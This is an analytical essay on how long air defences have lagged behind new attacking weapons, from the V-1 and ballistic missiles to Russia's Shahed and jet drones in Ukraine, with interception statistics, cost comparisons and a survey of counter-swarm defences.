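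The V-2 was hard to stop, but London was partly protected by how expensive the rocket was to build. According to Hill, a V-2 carried about as much explosive as a V-1 but took 20 times the productive effort. Around 1,100 rockets fell on or near Britain in almost seven months, killing about 2,700 people. Production cost would not limit an attack in the same way if a cheap drone were equally hard to stop.

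Soviet and American engineers had both intercepted long-range missiles in tests by 1962, about three years after the first such missiles entered service. But neither country found an affordable way to stop a large attack, because the attacker could add warheads and decoys for less than the defender would have to spend on interceptors. The two countries agreed to strict limits on missile defences in 1972. The United States opened one site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months. Since 2004 it has deployed a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small attack, such as one from North Korea, but they could not stop a large Russian attack.

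Defenders have made more progress against short-range missiles. The US Army claimed that its Patriot system did well against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, but critics found little evidence that it had destroyed many warheads. Improved Patriots did shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003, almost 60 years after the first V-2 attacks.

### The lags compared

| Attacking weapon | Serious damage begins | Working defence at scale | Lag | What closed the gap |
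|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber by day, against Britain | July 1940 | Before July 1940 | None | Radar and central control |
| Bomber by night, against Britain | September 1940 | March to May 1941 | 6 to 8 months | More precise radar, helped by moonlight |
| V-1 | June 1944 | Mid-August 1944 | About 2 months | New fuses and radar, moving the guns, more guns |
| Torpedo boat | 1878 | Late 1890s | Almost 20 years | Quick-firing guns, then larger and faster ships |
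| Anti-ship missile, against Israel | 1967 | 1973 | 6 years | Jamming, decoys and tactics |
| Anti-ship missile, against other large navies | 1967 | 1980s | About 15 to 20 years | Decoys, guns and missiles on most warships |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 1944 | About 2003, for limited attacks | Almost 60 years | Precise interceptors |
| Long-range ballistic missile, in a large attack | 1959 (in service, never used) | None by 2026 | More than 65 years so far | Nothing yet |

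The delays in this table range from zero to more than 65 years, so a lag of one generation of technology does not describe them. The two longest were for ballistic missiles, which were harder to stop than the other weapons because of their speed. Defences against long-range missiles with nuclear warheads also had to stop almost every one.

The length of the delay does not reliably predict the damage. Torpedo boats sank few warships in almost 20 years, while night bombers killed tens of thousands of people in eight months. An exposed target suffers only if an attacker has the weapon in large numbers and is at war.

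### Expecting attack to win when it did not

The table leaves out weapons that people wrongly expected to favour attack. Before 1914 most European general staffs believed that a determined offensive would win the next war quickly, even though observers in Manchuria in 1904 and 1905 had watched entrenched defenders with machine guns kill very large numbers of attackers. Japan had attacked and won, however, and many observers concluded that the attackers' spirit had decided the war.

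In August 1914 France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia all attacked. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August. By the end of the year trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland, and that front moved little until 1918. In 1984 Van Evera and Jack Snyder both called the pre-war belief in attacking a "cult of the offensive". Snyder argued that armies liked offensive plans partly because the plans served their own interests, such as prestige and independence.

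Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, see a similar habit in writing about drones. They object that scholars assume, without testing it, that new technology helps the attacker, and that forecasters expect drones to improve while air defences stay the same. They examined drones weighing more than 600 kilograms and found that they had no systematic advantage over modern, connected air defences. Flying low, for example, helps much less when the defender puts its radars on masts, hills or aircraft. Their result does not cover the Shahed, which weighs about 200 kilograms, and it assumes defences that most power stations and refineries lack.

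These errors are a reason to distrust confident predictions, even from well-informed people. Baldwin had sat for about ten years on the committee that oversaw British defence when he gave his speech, but less than three years later scientists demonstrated the technology that weakened his main argument.

### What five cases can prove

Five cases are too few to give a reliable average, especially when all five are famous. People remember weapons that surprised somebody and tend to forget those that were quickly countered. The German magnetic mine, for instance, alarmed Britain in November 1939, but the navy recovered one that month and was protecting ships against it within months. People also forget feared gaps in defence that passed without an attack, such as the American "window of vulnerability" in the Cold War or the "danger zone" that German admirals feared before 1914. Famous cases therefore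 probably overstate how often defenders were unprepared and how long they stayed exposed.

The shortest lags in the table leave out years of preparation. Britain spent about four years building its daylight system and five on radar for night fighters, and it had a plan against the V-1 six months before the first one arrived. If Britain had started work only after the first serious attack, it might have been exposed for years. The choice of starting date can also make a lag look shorter. German bombers had already hit London hard in 1917, and counting from then, the lag for daylight bombing would be 23 years instead of none.

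A new tactic or weapon could expose defenders again. Bombers came by night after failing by day, and the V-2 arrived as defenders were learning to stop the V-1. The Exocet flew lower than the missiles that Israel had defeated in 1973. But defenders could reuse much of what they had already built. The command system that directed fighters in 1940 also directed them against V-1s in 1944, which is one reason that defence improved in weeks.

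Defences have usually lagged behind new weapons, but the lag is not inevitable. Britain's daylight defence in 1940 was ready before the mass raids began. In the other cases, defenders needed anything from two months to decades to field enough of what worked. The lag was short when they had started early and could adapt guns, radars and aircraft they already had. It can also last indefinitely, as with ballistic missiles, when each extra weapon costs the attacker less than it costs the defender to stop it.

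## What have the wars since 2022 shown about the lag?

Russia has changed its long-range drone campaign against Ukraine twice since 2022. It first launched many more drones, including decoys, and later fitted drones with jet engines. After each change, more drones got through until Ukraine adapted, and we can estimate each delay to within a few months. A reasonable threshold for a successful defence is stopping 90% of drones, because Ukraine stopped about that share before the mass launches and again shortly before the jets arrived in large numbers.

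### Shaheds, decoys and jets

Russia began launching Shahed drones in September 2022, two months after American officials warned that Iran would supply them. Ukraine used what it had or could get quickly, including machine guns on pickup trucks, German anti-aircraft guns, missiles and jammers. In the first nights of January 2023, its air force reported shooting down every drone in raids of about 40. The delay was about four months, and Ukraine ended it without having to invent anything. Between September 2022 and December 2024, Russia launched more than 14,700 one-way attack drones, and around 90% failed to reach their targets, according to *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

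Russia's early raids were small. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* puts the average at about 130 launches a week before September 2024 and more than 1,000 by March 2025. Ukraine coped well with the larger numbers at first. According to Anokhin's monthly figures, only about 3% of drones got past the defence in January and February 2025, but the share rose to 9% in March, 16% in April and 19% in October.

Larger numbers cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia launched 42% fewer drones in April than in March. Anokhin gives other reasons: new 16-element antennas made the drones harder to jam, cameras and radio modems let operators change a drone's route in flight, and many targets were close to the border, which shortened the flight. The antennas probably mattered a great deal, since Ukraine had increasingly relied on jamming when there were too many drones to shoot at.

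The largest raids were among the least successful. In some of them, only about 5% of the drones got past the defences, compared with 40% to 50% on some days with 100 to 200 drones. Welsch likewise found in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XV* that the interception rate did not fall in March 2026 when Russia sent 982 drones and missiles within 24 hours, a record at the time. This is probably because drones in large raids often fly deep into Ukraine and pass many defenders on the way, while a drone aimed at Kharkiv, near the border, passes few. Russia did not saturate the defences of the whole country, though it may have saturated those of particular sites.

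Interceptor drones brought the interception rate back up. Ukraine had proved them in combat in 2025 and began to use them at scale in 2026. According to Ukrainian officials, by February 2026 they accounted for about 30% of kills nationally and more than 70% of Shahed downings around Kyiv. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of target, but the difference suggests that the capital had far more interceptors and crews than most of the country. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% from February to March. The national interception rate returned to 90% in March. Welsch counts 671 drones that got past the defence that month, down from 1,077 in October 2025. This lag lasted about 18 months from the start of the mass launches, or 12 from the first clear rise in leakage.

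Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Harasym and colleagues write that Ukraine's political and military leaders failed to anticipate them. The leaders had plenty of warning, however. *Drone Saturation*, whose data end in spring 2025, already described the Geran-3, a jet-powered version of the Shahed, as in production. In January 2026 Anokhin noted that reports of such drones were increasing and that a Ukrainian interceptor, the Sting, had shot some down.

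Ukraine stopped only 50% to 60% of Russia's jet drones over the summer of 2026, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 2, 2026*. Russia needed fewer drones to do the same damage, so it launched fewer and stockpiled the rest for the winter. An attacker can therefore benefit from a period of exposure even after it ends.

| Change in the attack | In quantity from | Ukraine stops about 90% | Delay | Main reply |
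|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Shaheds | September 2022 | January 2023 | About 4 months | Guns, missiles and jamming |
| Mass launches, decoys, better antennas | September 2024 | March 2026 | 12 to 18 months | Interceptor drones |
| Jet engines | June 2026 | Not by early December 2026 | 6 months so far | Fighter aircraft, guns, faster interceptors |

These delays are about as long as the shorter ones of the Second World War. Jet-powered drones best support the claim that defenders need a superior weapon, because most interceptor drones were too slow to chase them. But Ukraine's most capable reply is an old one, the fighter aircraft. F-16s, a type that entered service in the 1970s, account for 40% of the jet drones shot down, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Drapatyi, told reporters on 6 December (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).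 Mirages and MiG-29s also play a significant part, according to Myronyshena (2026), in *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. Ukraine has few of these aircraft, and Drapatyi said it struggles to get enough air-to-air missiles for them, so it still needs a fast, cheap interceptor.

### What counts as an interception

All these percentages come from Ukrainian reports, which normally combine drones that Ukraine shot down with drones that it "suppressed", meaning that they went off course or disappeared from radar. A jammed Shahed that crashes in a field is a success for the defence, but a decoy that runs out of fuel can be counted in the same way, so the percentages may overstate how many drones the defence stopped.

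Decoys also make leakage harder to interpret. Russia launched 5,131 drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were armed. Of the total, 886 drones, or 17%, got past the defence. The leakage among armed drones was 29% if all 886 were armed, and 17% if decoys got through as often as armed drones did. It could have been lower still, because crews who recognise a decoy may let it pass to save an interceptor.

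In Anokhin's table, hits and interceptions always add up exactly to launches, so the 886 "hits" are all the drones that Ukraine did not report as intercepted, including any that missed. Welsch counts drones that got past the defences separately from places struck. In March 2026, 671 drones got past, and the air force's daily reports listed 515 places struck.

Ukrainian authorities also publish conflicting totals. The General Staff counted 6,473 Shaheds of all types in October 2026 and said Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of them, or 75% (the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026)). Critical Threats found that the air force's daily reports for the same month add up to 5,169 of 6,158, or 84%. The air force includes several types of decoy, which would raise its rate but should also have made its total larger than the General Staff's,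 and its total is smaller. Critical Threats could not explain the difference.

The figures for September also conflict. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine intercepted about 55% of 2,730 jet drones, or about 1,500. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Effective Is Ukraine's Air Defense?*, the air force claimed 1,935, which would be 71% of the same total. A change of a few percentage points from one month to the next therefore means little unless both months' figures come from the same authority.

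Despite this uncertainty, Ukraine clearly stops a much larger share of Shaheds than of ballistic missiles. It often stops more than 85% of Shaheds but stopped only 10.2% of ballistic missiles in the first part of 2026, according to CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*. Welsch puts the rate for ballistic missiles at about 35% for March. The two sources must count different types of missile, because Welsch lists 160 for February and March and CSIS lists 167 for the year up to about July. The rate had not recovered by September to November, when Ukraine shot down 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8%, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

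### Better interception, but as many jets getting through

Ukraine has stopped a larger share of Russia's jet-powered drones since the summer. The General Staff reported stopping 66% in October and 77% in the week of 22 to 28 November, when 255 got through (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). In early December, Drapatyi said that Ukraine was stopping at least 80% of them and, depending on the weather, 95% to 100% of ordinary Shaheds. His claim for ordinary Shaheds seems a little high compared with the General Staff's figures of 89% for October and, for all drones without jet engines, 91% in late November.

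Russia meanwhile launched more jets. The General Staff did not publish the number for October, but one can work it out from the rates. An overall rate of 75% requires a mix of about 60% jets and 40% ordinary Shaheds, so around 3,900 of the 6,473 were jets. The August figures in the table are less reliable than the others because they come from a blog post, *Russia's New Jet Drones Are Four Times Harder to Stop* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026).

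| Period | Jets launched | Stopped | Got past |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 1,500 | 50–60% | 600–750 |
| August 2026 | 2,800 | 60% | 1,120 |
| September 2026 | 2,730 | 55% | 1,230 |
| October 2026 | 3,900 | 66% | 1,330 |
| 22–28 November 2026 | 1,100 | 77% | 255 |

At the pace of that week in November, about 1,100 jets would get past Ukraine's defences in a month, roughly as many as in August. Ukraine has nearly halved the share that gets past since September, but Russia has offset most of that improvement by launching more. In October, jets made up 60% of the Shaheds but about four fifths of those that got past.

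The air force's daily reports give a better picture. Owl Insight, a blog that tracks both campaigns, used them to count 2,809 jets in November, of which 747 got past the defences (Owl Insight, 2026, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*). That total is hard to reconcile with the General Staff's 1,100 in a single week, unless Russia launched about 40% of the month's jets in that week or the daily reports leave out many daytime raids. Both totals are well below the 6,500 jets that Ukraine's prime minister had warned Russia could launch that month (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*).

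Some defenders reached 80% well before the country as a whole, which got there in about December. On 30 September the air force reported stopping 84% of the jets in one daytime raid, 146 in all, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). By late October some units were reporting about 80%, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026), while the national rate for the month was 66%. Some of that difference may be luck or location, but it is what one would expect if Ukraine had a working defence and needed about two months to spread it. The Euronews article also reports that recent restrictions on American satellite services had exposed how much Ukraine depends on American technology.

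### What it costs to stop a drone

Commentators often illustrate the defender's problem by comparing the price of a Patriot missile with that of a Shahed drone. The newest Patriot interceptor costs more than $3 million, and CSIS puts the price of a Shahed at $35,000. The cost-exchange ratio is therefore about 86 to 1 for one missile, or 171 to 1 if the crew fires two to be safe. Estimates of the Shahed's price range from $20,000 to $80,000, which puts the ratio for one missile between 38 and 150 to 1.

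Ukraine avoids this by using cheaper weapons wherever it can. Suppose that an interceptor drone costs $4,000 and succeeds 65% of the time. The average cost of a kill is then

$4,000 / 0.65 = about $6,150

On these figures, the defender spends 18% of what the attacker does. Shooting down a Shahed would still cost less than the Shahed itself if only one in eight interceptors hit its target. Weapon prices therefore no longer favour attackers who use slow drones.

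The full cost of a kill is higher. It depends on whether failures include sorties that never find the target, as happens to many crews. If only one sortie in four ends in a kill, and each uses up an interceptor, a kill costs $16,000. Decoys also raise the cost. At the December 2025 ratio of about 1.7 drones in total for every armed one, $6,150 per kill becomes about $10,300 per armed drone.

The crews and sensors can cost more than the interceptors. Suppose a team costs $500,000 a year, including its vehicle, radar and pay. If it shoots down 50 drones in that year, it adds $10,000 to the cost of each interception, and the defender still spends less than half as much as the attacker. A team in a quiet region that shoots down five adds $100,000 to each, and the defender spends three times as much as the attacker with the same interceptor. The defender has to pay for the quiet team anyway, because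 Russia could send its drones there next. In this example, the defender is at a disadvantage because of the number of places it has to cover, not the price of the interceptor.

The cost ratio leaves out the damage prevented, so even a $3 million missile can be worth firing at a Shahed if no cheaper weapon can reach it in time. The more serious objection to firing it is that the defender may soon need it against a ballistic missile, which an interceptor drone cannot stop.

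CSIS calculated what each successful strike costs the attacker, because its data didn't show which weapon stopped each drone. If one drone in ten arrives and each costs $35,000, Russia pays $350,000 for each target struck. Russia's cheapest missile by this measure, the Kh-22, costs around $1 million per target struck, though it carries about 20 times as much explosive as a Shahed. The data didn't separate decoys from armed drones, so the cost of a successful Shahed strike may be lower.

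The same method shows why Russia switched to jets. In October an ordinary Shahed had an 11% chance of getting past the defences and a jet had a 34% chance, so jets gave Russia cheaper hits as long as each cost less than about three times as much as an ordinary Shahed. With Drapatyi's December figures, that limit is at least four times. Ukraine is shooting down more of the jets, but its progress against the older drones has made jets relatively more attractive to Russia.

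### Defending a much larger country

Russia has the same problem as Ukraine over a territory about 28 times as large. Its defence ministry claims to have shot down more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones since January 2026. The claimed daily average rose from 118 at the start of the year to 537 in November, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). The ministry reports only the drones it says it destroyed, and Ukraine does not publish how many it launches, so nobody outside the two governments can calculate an interception rate. Owl Insight considers the Russian figures heavily manipulated, because people in Russia keep posting videos of successful strikes.

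RUSI has estimated that about 10% of Ukraine's drones arrive when they saturate Russian defences or find a breach in them. If that applied to all of November, when Russia claimed 15,848 kills, about 1,760 drones would have got through, compared with the 1,137 Russian drones that Ukraine's air force counted as getting past its defences that month. The comparison is rough because the Russian total is inflated and the drones differ in size and target, but it suggests that a country can stop about nine drones in ten and still suffer serious damage. In late March, attacks on ports and other oil facilities temporarily blocked up to 40% of Russia's oil export capacity, according to Welsch.

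Russia started the war with far more air defence than Ukraine but still has to concentrate it around key targets. Welsch adds that Ukraine has increasingly attacked the defences themselves. Weapons that cost $30,000 to $40,000 can destroy a short-range Tor system worth $25 million or more, and each loss opens a gap that later drones can use. The cost-exchange ratio doesn't account for this because it is calculated as if attackers only try to fly past the defences.

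The distance to targets deep inside Russia gives defenders hours of warning against drones launched from Ukraine. That distance did not help in June 2025, when Ukraine launched small drones from trucks near Russian air bases in Operation Spider's Web.

### American forces in Iraq, Jordan and the Red Sea

American forces faced much smaller attacks and defended themselves with much more expensive weapons. Between October 2023 and early February 2024, Iranian-backed militias attacked American bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan more than 160 times. The defenders stopped most of the drones, but on 28 January 2024 one hit Tower 22, a small base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40. The defenders did not engage it, apparently because they either did not detect it or mistook it for an American drone returning at the same time, so a faster interceptor would not have helped.

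The defence held better at sea. From late 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen fired drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea. By January 2025 the US Navy had used about 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles, at roughly $2 million and $4 million each, as well as 160 rounds from ships' guns. The Houthis never hit an American warship, but they attacked around a hundred merchant ships, sank two in 2024 and two more in July 2025, and drove most container traffic to the longer route around Africa. The destroyers could defend themselves and the ships near them, but there were too few to cover the whole route. American fighter jets later began shooting down drones with laser-guided rockets that the US military already had for ground targets. Each rocket cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, about as much as a drone.

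With enough preparation and warning, a defence can stop almost everything. In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones at Israel, more than 1,000 kilometres away, along with cruise and ballistic missiles. The drones took hours to arrive, and according to the Israeli military none entered Israeli airspace, because Israeli, American and other aircraft shot them down on the way. But Iran had given its opponents days to prepare, and few defenders have that many fighters available for one night.

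### Patriots against Iran

The Iran war of 2026 showed how quickly even the richest armed forces can run short of interceptors. The United States and its allies fired around 800 Patriot interceptors in the first days of March, and by other estimates more than 1,000 in the first two weeks. Ukraine had received about 600 in four years, according to Welsch. In its earlier study of Shahed costs, CSIS put production of the newest Patriot interceptor at 48 a month. Replacing 1,000 at that rate would take almost 21 months, although manufacturers have since been trying to increase output.

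These totals include interceptors fired at ballistic missiles, for which there is often no cheaper alternative, and Welsch does not say how many were used against drones. Each Patriot that hit a drone left one fewer for the missiles that only a Patriot or a similar interceptor can stop. Ukraine had already used cheap interceptor drones successfully in combat in 2025, and American officials had complained for years about the cost of shooting down drones. A shortage of cheap defences in March 2026 was therefore probably due more to what governments had ordered than to what engineers could build.

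### What these drones can show about swarms

Most of the drones in these wars followed a stored route or were flown by a pilot. They are still good evidence on production, cost, speed and coverage, because a swarm would need similar airframes and would cross the same defended territory. Better software would not make a Shahed faster or quieter, so a gun that can hit the current version could probably hit the improved one.

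The interception rates may not hold against swarms, and even if they did, a swarm could do more damage at the same rate. Suppose Russia sends ten drones at each of ten targets and Ukraine stops 90% of them at random. On average ten drones get through, but some targets are hit more than once and others are missed. Each target has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of being missed, so on average the drones hit six or seven targets. A swarm that reassigned targets after each loss could send the ten survivors to ten different targets, or all to the most important one, if they had enough fuel and the losses came early enough.

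Drones that react to interceptors might also be harder to stop. Most Shaheds do not detect an interceptor behind them, so interceptors would probably succeed less often against a swarm that shares warnings than they do against Shaheds. But a swarm needs radio links, which the defender can detect and jam, and extra equipment, which makes each drone more expensive. The cameras and modems that Russia has added to some Shaheds also require trained operators, and Anokhin suspects that this helped limit the number of launches in late 2025. Autonomous drones would need fewer operators but more capable computers.

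The delays in Ukraine lasted months because people had to carry out each step. Russian engineers changed an antenna or an engine, factories produced it, and Ukrainian commanders noticed the result and ordered new equipment. Software could change a swarm's tactics during a single raid, far faster than any defender can order equipment. How much that would matter depends on whether the defence can also adapt during the raid, which no war so far has tested.

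## Must the answer to a swarm be another swarm?

Guns, rockets, lasers, microwaves, jammers and crewed aircraft can all stop drones, and shelters can limit the damage from those that get through. Most of these defences don't depend on having better drones than the attacker, whereas a defender who could use only a swarm would need better drones or better software each time the attacker improved. However, autonomy makes jamming much less effective, and microwave weapons, the defence best suited to stopping swarms of small drones, were still prototypes in the American armed forces in 2025.

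### Guns and guided rockets

Guns work best against small drones when the shells explode near the target and don't need a direct hit. Some shells sense the drone with a proximity fuse. Others, such as the German AHEAD round, burst at a set time in front of the drone and release a cloud of tungsten pellets. The gun only has to be accurate enough to put the cloud in the drone's path.

Pettyjohn and Campbell list what American forces pay for each round. The last column compares this with a Shahed that costs $35,000.

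| Weapon | Price per round | Share or multiple of a Shahed's price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm gun | $80 | 0.2% |
| 30 mm gun | $203 | 0.6% |
| APKWS guided rocket | $24,900 | 71% |
| Coyote interceptor | $126,500 | 3.6 times |
| Stinger missile | $480,000 | 14 times |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1,370,000 | 39 times |

Guns use many rounds for each drone but are still cheap to fire. The Land-Based Phalanx, a 20 mm gun system, fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, and a two-second burst costs $12,000. The army's newer mobile air-defence vehicle has a 30 mm gun that fires only 200 rounds a minute. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider that too slow for small drones and recommend buying shells with proximity fuses for such guns.

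They also describe how one American brigade, defending eight bases in the Middle East between October 2023 and February 2024, shot down 93 of about 115 drones, or 81%. All its successes came from established weapons, including Phalanx guns and two British systems. The weapon it used most and found most reliable was the Coyote, a small jet-powered interceptor that is itself a kind of drone. The result was good, but the attacks were weak, as most drones came singly or in pairs and the largest group was five Shaheds arriving 15 minutes apart.

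Rockets reach farther than guns. The APKWS is an old unguided rocket with a guidance kit that follows a laser spot, so an operator has to keep a laser pointed at the drone. According to RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, published in September 2026, Russia's Geran drones frequently carry sensors that detect laser designators and spotlights and trigger a turn or a shallow dive. These manoeuvres make it harder to keep the laser on the drone, though a rocket may still hit it. Supply is another problem. In June 2025 the United States diverted anti-drone rockets intended for Ukraine to its own forces in the Middle East.

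### One drone at a time, or many

A laser has to keep its beam on one spot on a drone until the heat makes some part fail, and then turn to the next drone. Suppose a laser can reach three kilometres and needs six seconds per drone, including the turn. If a group of ordinary Shaheds arrived together at 50 metres per second, the laser could destroy ten of them before the rest got past. At 140 metres per second it could destroy only three. Dust, humidity and bad weather weaken the beam, and the power supply and cooling equipment make powerful lasers difficult to move.

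The American army sent four 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East in 2024, and soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that inadequate testing may be partly to blame, since the army restricts laser tests for fear of damaging satellites and other objects in the sky. Israel has had better results. Its defence ministry announced in May 2025 that prototype lasers had shot down dozens of drones during the war with Hezbollah, and that December it delivered the first operational Iron Beam, a more powerful laser. Lasers can work in combat, but many drones arriving together would still overwhelm a single laser.

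A high-power microwave weapon sends out a pulse that can disrupt or burn out the electronics of every drone in its beam. Pettyjohn and Campbell call it the technology "most capable of defeating swarms". A swarm gets much of its advantage from reassigning targets after each loss, which it can't do if all its drones fail together. The attackers could respond by spreading the drones out and approaching from several sides.

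Microwave weapons reach only a few kilometres. An ordinary Shahed covers three kilometres in a minute and a jet-powered one in about 21 seconds, so if the weapon fails, there may be no time for anything else to stop the drone. Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore want microwaves as the last layer of a defence that also has guns and interceptors. A large air base would need several microwave weapons, and they can also damage friendly electronics. Missiles that home in on radio emissions could attack them, and China will probably shield some of its drones against microwaves.

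The claim about swarms covers only drones in the two lightest American categories, which weigh up to about 25 kilograms. A Shahed weighs roughly eight times that limit. Microwaves might still disable it, but Pettyjohn and Campbell give no evidence of that, so a swarm of Shahed-sized drones might call for a different defence.

The judgement rests mainly on how microwaves work. The army received four prototypes and successfully tested one in the Philippines in May 2025, and Leonidas brought down 49 quadcopters in a test that August, but neither was in combat. Pettyjohn and Campbell give reasons to distrust tests. The brigade in the Middle East tried various prototype defences that had easily beaten imitation enemy drones at home, but all of them failed against real Iranian drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell also complain that American tests of electromagnetic weapons in particular are unrealistic.

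The army has also spent far more on lasers, which account for most of the roughly $1.7 billion it has put into directed-energy research since 2015. It began investing in microwaves only in 2022 and had spent about $80 million on them by September 2025. If microwaves are as promising as Pettyjohn and Campbell think, part of the delay comes from the army's funding choices.

### How autonomy weakens jamming

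A jammer drowns out the radio signal from a pilot to a drone, and the drone then usually flies home or falls to the ground. Both the pilot's signal and the jammer's noise weaken with the square of the distance they travel. If the two transmitters are equally powerful and nothing blocks them, noise from a jammer one kilometre from the drone is 100 times stronger when it arrives than the signal from a pilot ten kilometres away.

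Autonomy takes away this advantage. A drone that can recognise its target needs no pilot for the last part of the flight, so the jammer may break the link too late. A drone that needs no pilot at all has no control link to break. Some Russian and Ukrainian drones avoid jamming with a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits their range and can catch on trees. Autonomous software has neither drawback. An attacker whose drones already carry suitable cameras and computers could undo a jamming defence with an update that left the drones' speed, size and appearance unchanged, though guns and nets would work as before.

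A swarm does have radio links between its drones, but these are harder to jam. A signal from a drone 100 metres away is 100 times stronger than one from an equally powerful jammer one kilometre away, so the jammer would need more than 100 times the power to drown it out. Even then, each drone might carry on alone towards its last target.

Jamming satellite navigation is often easier because the signals are very weak when they reach the ground. Russian jamming kept most American-made drones from operating effectively in Ukraine. But the Iranian-made drones that attacked American bases used inertial navigation, which works out a drone's position from its own movements without receiving any signal. This becomes less accurate over long distances unless the drone can correct its estimated position, for example by comparing the ground with a stored map. The extra equipment raises the drone's price,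 so jamming can still make attacks more expensive even when it no longer stops them.

### Jet trainers instead of fighters

Ukraine's F-16s have shot down well over 1,000 attack drones since 2024, according to RUSI. This has worn out the aircraft, created maintenance backlogs and left Ukraine seriously short of air-to-air missiles. NATO countries have also used fighters against drones that crossed their borders. Dutch F-35s shot down several over Poland in September 2025, and between July and September 2026 Romanian, Spanish and Italian fighters destroyed at least five more.

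RUSI's Justin Bronk proposes a multinational NATO squadron of armed jet trainers to do this work more cheaply. Trainers use existing technology and are much faster than jet-powered Gerans, which cruise at 350 to 500 kilometres an hour, but they would have to catch them at night, in poor weather and without reliable satellite navigation. Aircraft without a suitable radar would need a second crew member to search for the drone's faint heat with a camera. Bronk thinks the work takes too much practice for flying instructors or reservists to do part-time. The crews would also be in danger, because some Gerans now carry cameras or even small anti-aircraft missiles for use against pursuing aircraft.

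A squadron of trainer aircraft could deal with the drones that now occasionally cross NATO's borders, but in a war it would face far more of them. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia builds about 3,000 jet-powered drones a month. Trainers would need a large stock of cheap weapons, and guns and interceptors would have to shoot down some of the drones.

### Making hits do less damage

Passive defences don't have to detect a drone or react in time. Nets and cages can stop a small drone before its warhead explodes against the target, though they do little against bombs dropped from above or warheads with a timed fuse. Hangars protect aircraft from direct hits by individual drones but may fail under repeated hits. Bunkers protect people who have enough warning to reach them. Armour can save a vehicle from small explosives but makes it heavier, and Russian tanks covered in sheet metal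 have remained vulnerable to anti-tank weapons.

Better coordination may help attacking drones defeat decoys, though it does not weaken a concrete roof. If an air base has ten aircraft and thirty decoys, and the drones choose among them at random, only about a quarter of the hits will be on real aircraft. Drones that share what they see from several angles may pick out more of the decoys. A convincing decoy then needs the heat, radar and radio signature of a real aircraft, which makes it more expensive. Ukraine uses large numbers of simple wooden decoys to draw expensive Russian missiles, but Russia loses much less money when it wastes a cheap drone on one.

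Spreading equipment out also limits what one attack can destroy, but it gives the defender more places to protect. Pettyjohn and Campbell saw this in a tabletop exercise about a war over Taiwan. On Yonaguni, a Japanese island of less than 29 square kilometres, the American positions could protect each other, and the players had ample defences against the first two Chinese attacks. On Mindanao in the Philippines, the air bases were about 160 kilometres apart, and the players did not have enough weapons to cover them all. The last attack on Yonaguni was a swarm of about 220 small drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that defences which engage drones one by one will fail at some point, but the exercise cannot show how many drones that would take, because the organisers scripted the attacks and the players only planned their response.

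### What held for large drones

Calcara and colleagues made the best-known case against a drone advantage in 2022, before most of the evidence from Ukraine was available. They tested the common assumption that drones are hard to stop because they are small, slow and fly low, using the engineering literature on radar and air defence to work out how much each feature shortens the distance at which radar detects a drone. They also pointed out that a shorter detection distance can make an attack easier without making it easy. If the distance falls from 300 to 200 kilometres, the defenders still have time to respond, but if it falls from 130 to 30 kilometres, they may not.

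Size matters less than it seems. Radar engineers describe how strongly an object reflects radar by its cross-section, σ, and the detection distance R changes only with its fourth root:

R₂ / R₁ = (σ₂ / σ₁)^(1/4)

Halving a drone's radar cross-section shortens the distance at which radar can detect it by about 15%, and cutting the cross-section by 99% shortens that distance by about two thirds. Large drones do not have small cross-sections. The Turkish TB2 has a longer wingspan than an F-16, and the missiles and camera under it also reflect radar.

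Low flight helps more, because the curve of the earth hides the drone. A radar on the ground can detect an aircraft at an altitude of ten kilometres from more than 400 kilometres away, but one at 200 metres from only 80 kilometres away. Defenders can respond by raising the radar. By the standard formula for the radar horizon, a radar five metres above flat ground can detect a drone flying at 30 metres from at most about 32 kilometres away, while a radar on a hill 100 metres high can detect it from at most about 64. A small drone may reflect too little to be detected that far out.

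Slow flight helps drones evade radar because radars filter out slow objects such as birds and cars. But operators can change the filter, and modern computers can track the extra objects. Flying slowly also gives guns more time to shoot the drones.

Later events support the study's conclusion that large drones have no systematic advantage over modern air defences. Early in the war, Russia shot down eight or nine of the roughly 20 TB2s Ukraine was thought to have, and a Ukrainian pilot said they were "almost useless" once Russia had built up its defences. Houthi forces later shot down at least a dozen American MQ-9 Reapers.

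### What changes for small ones

Calcara and colleagues left out small drones, arguing that their short range and light payload limited them to tactical effects at most. That reason has not held up, since small drones damaged bombers deep inside Russia in Operation Spider's Web. The study's 600-kilogram threshold also excluded the Shahed, which flies more than 1,000 kilometres.

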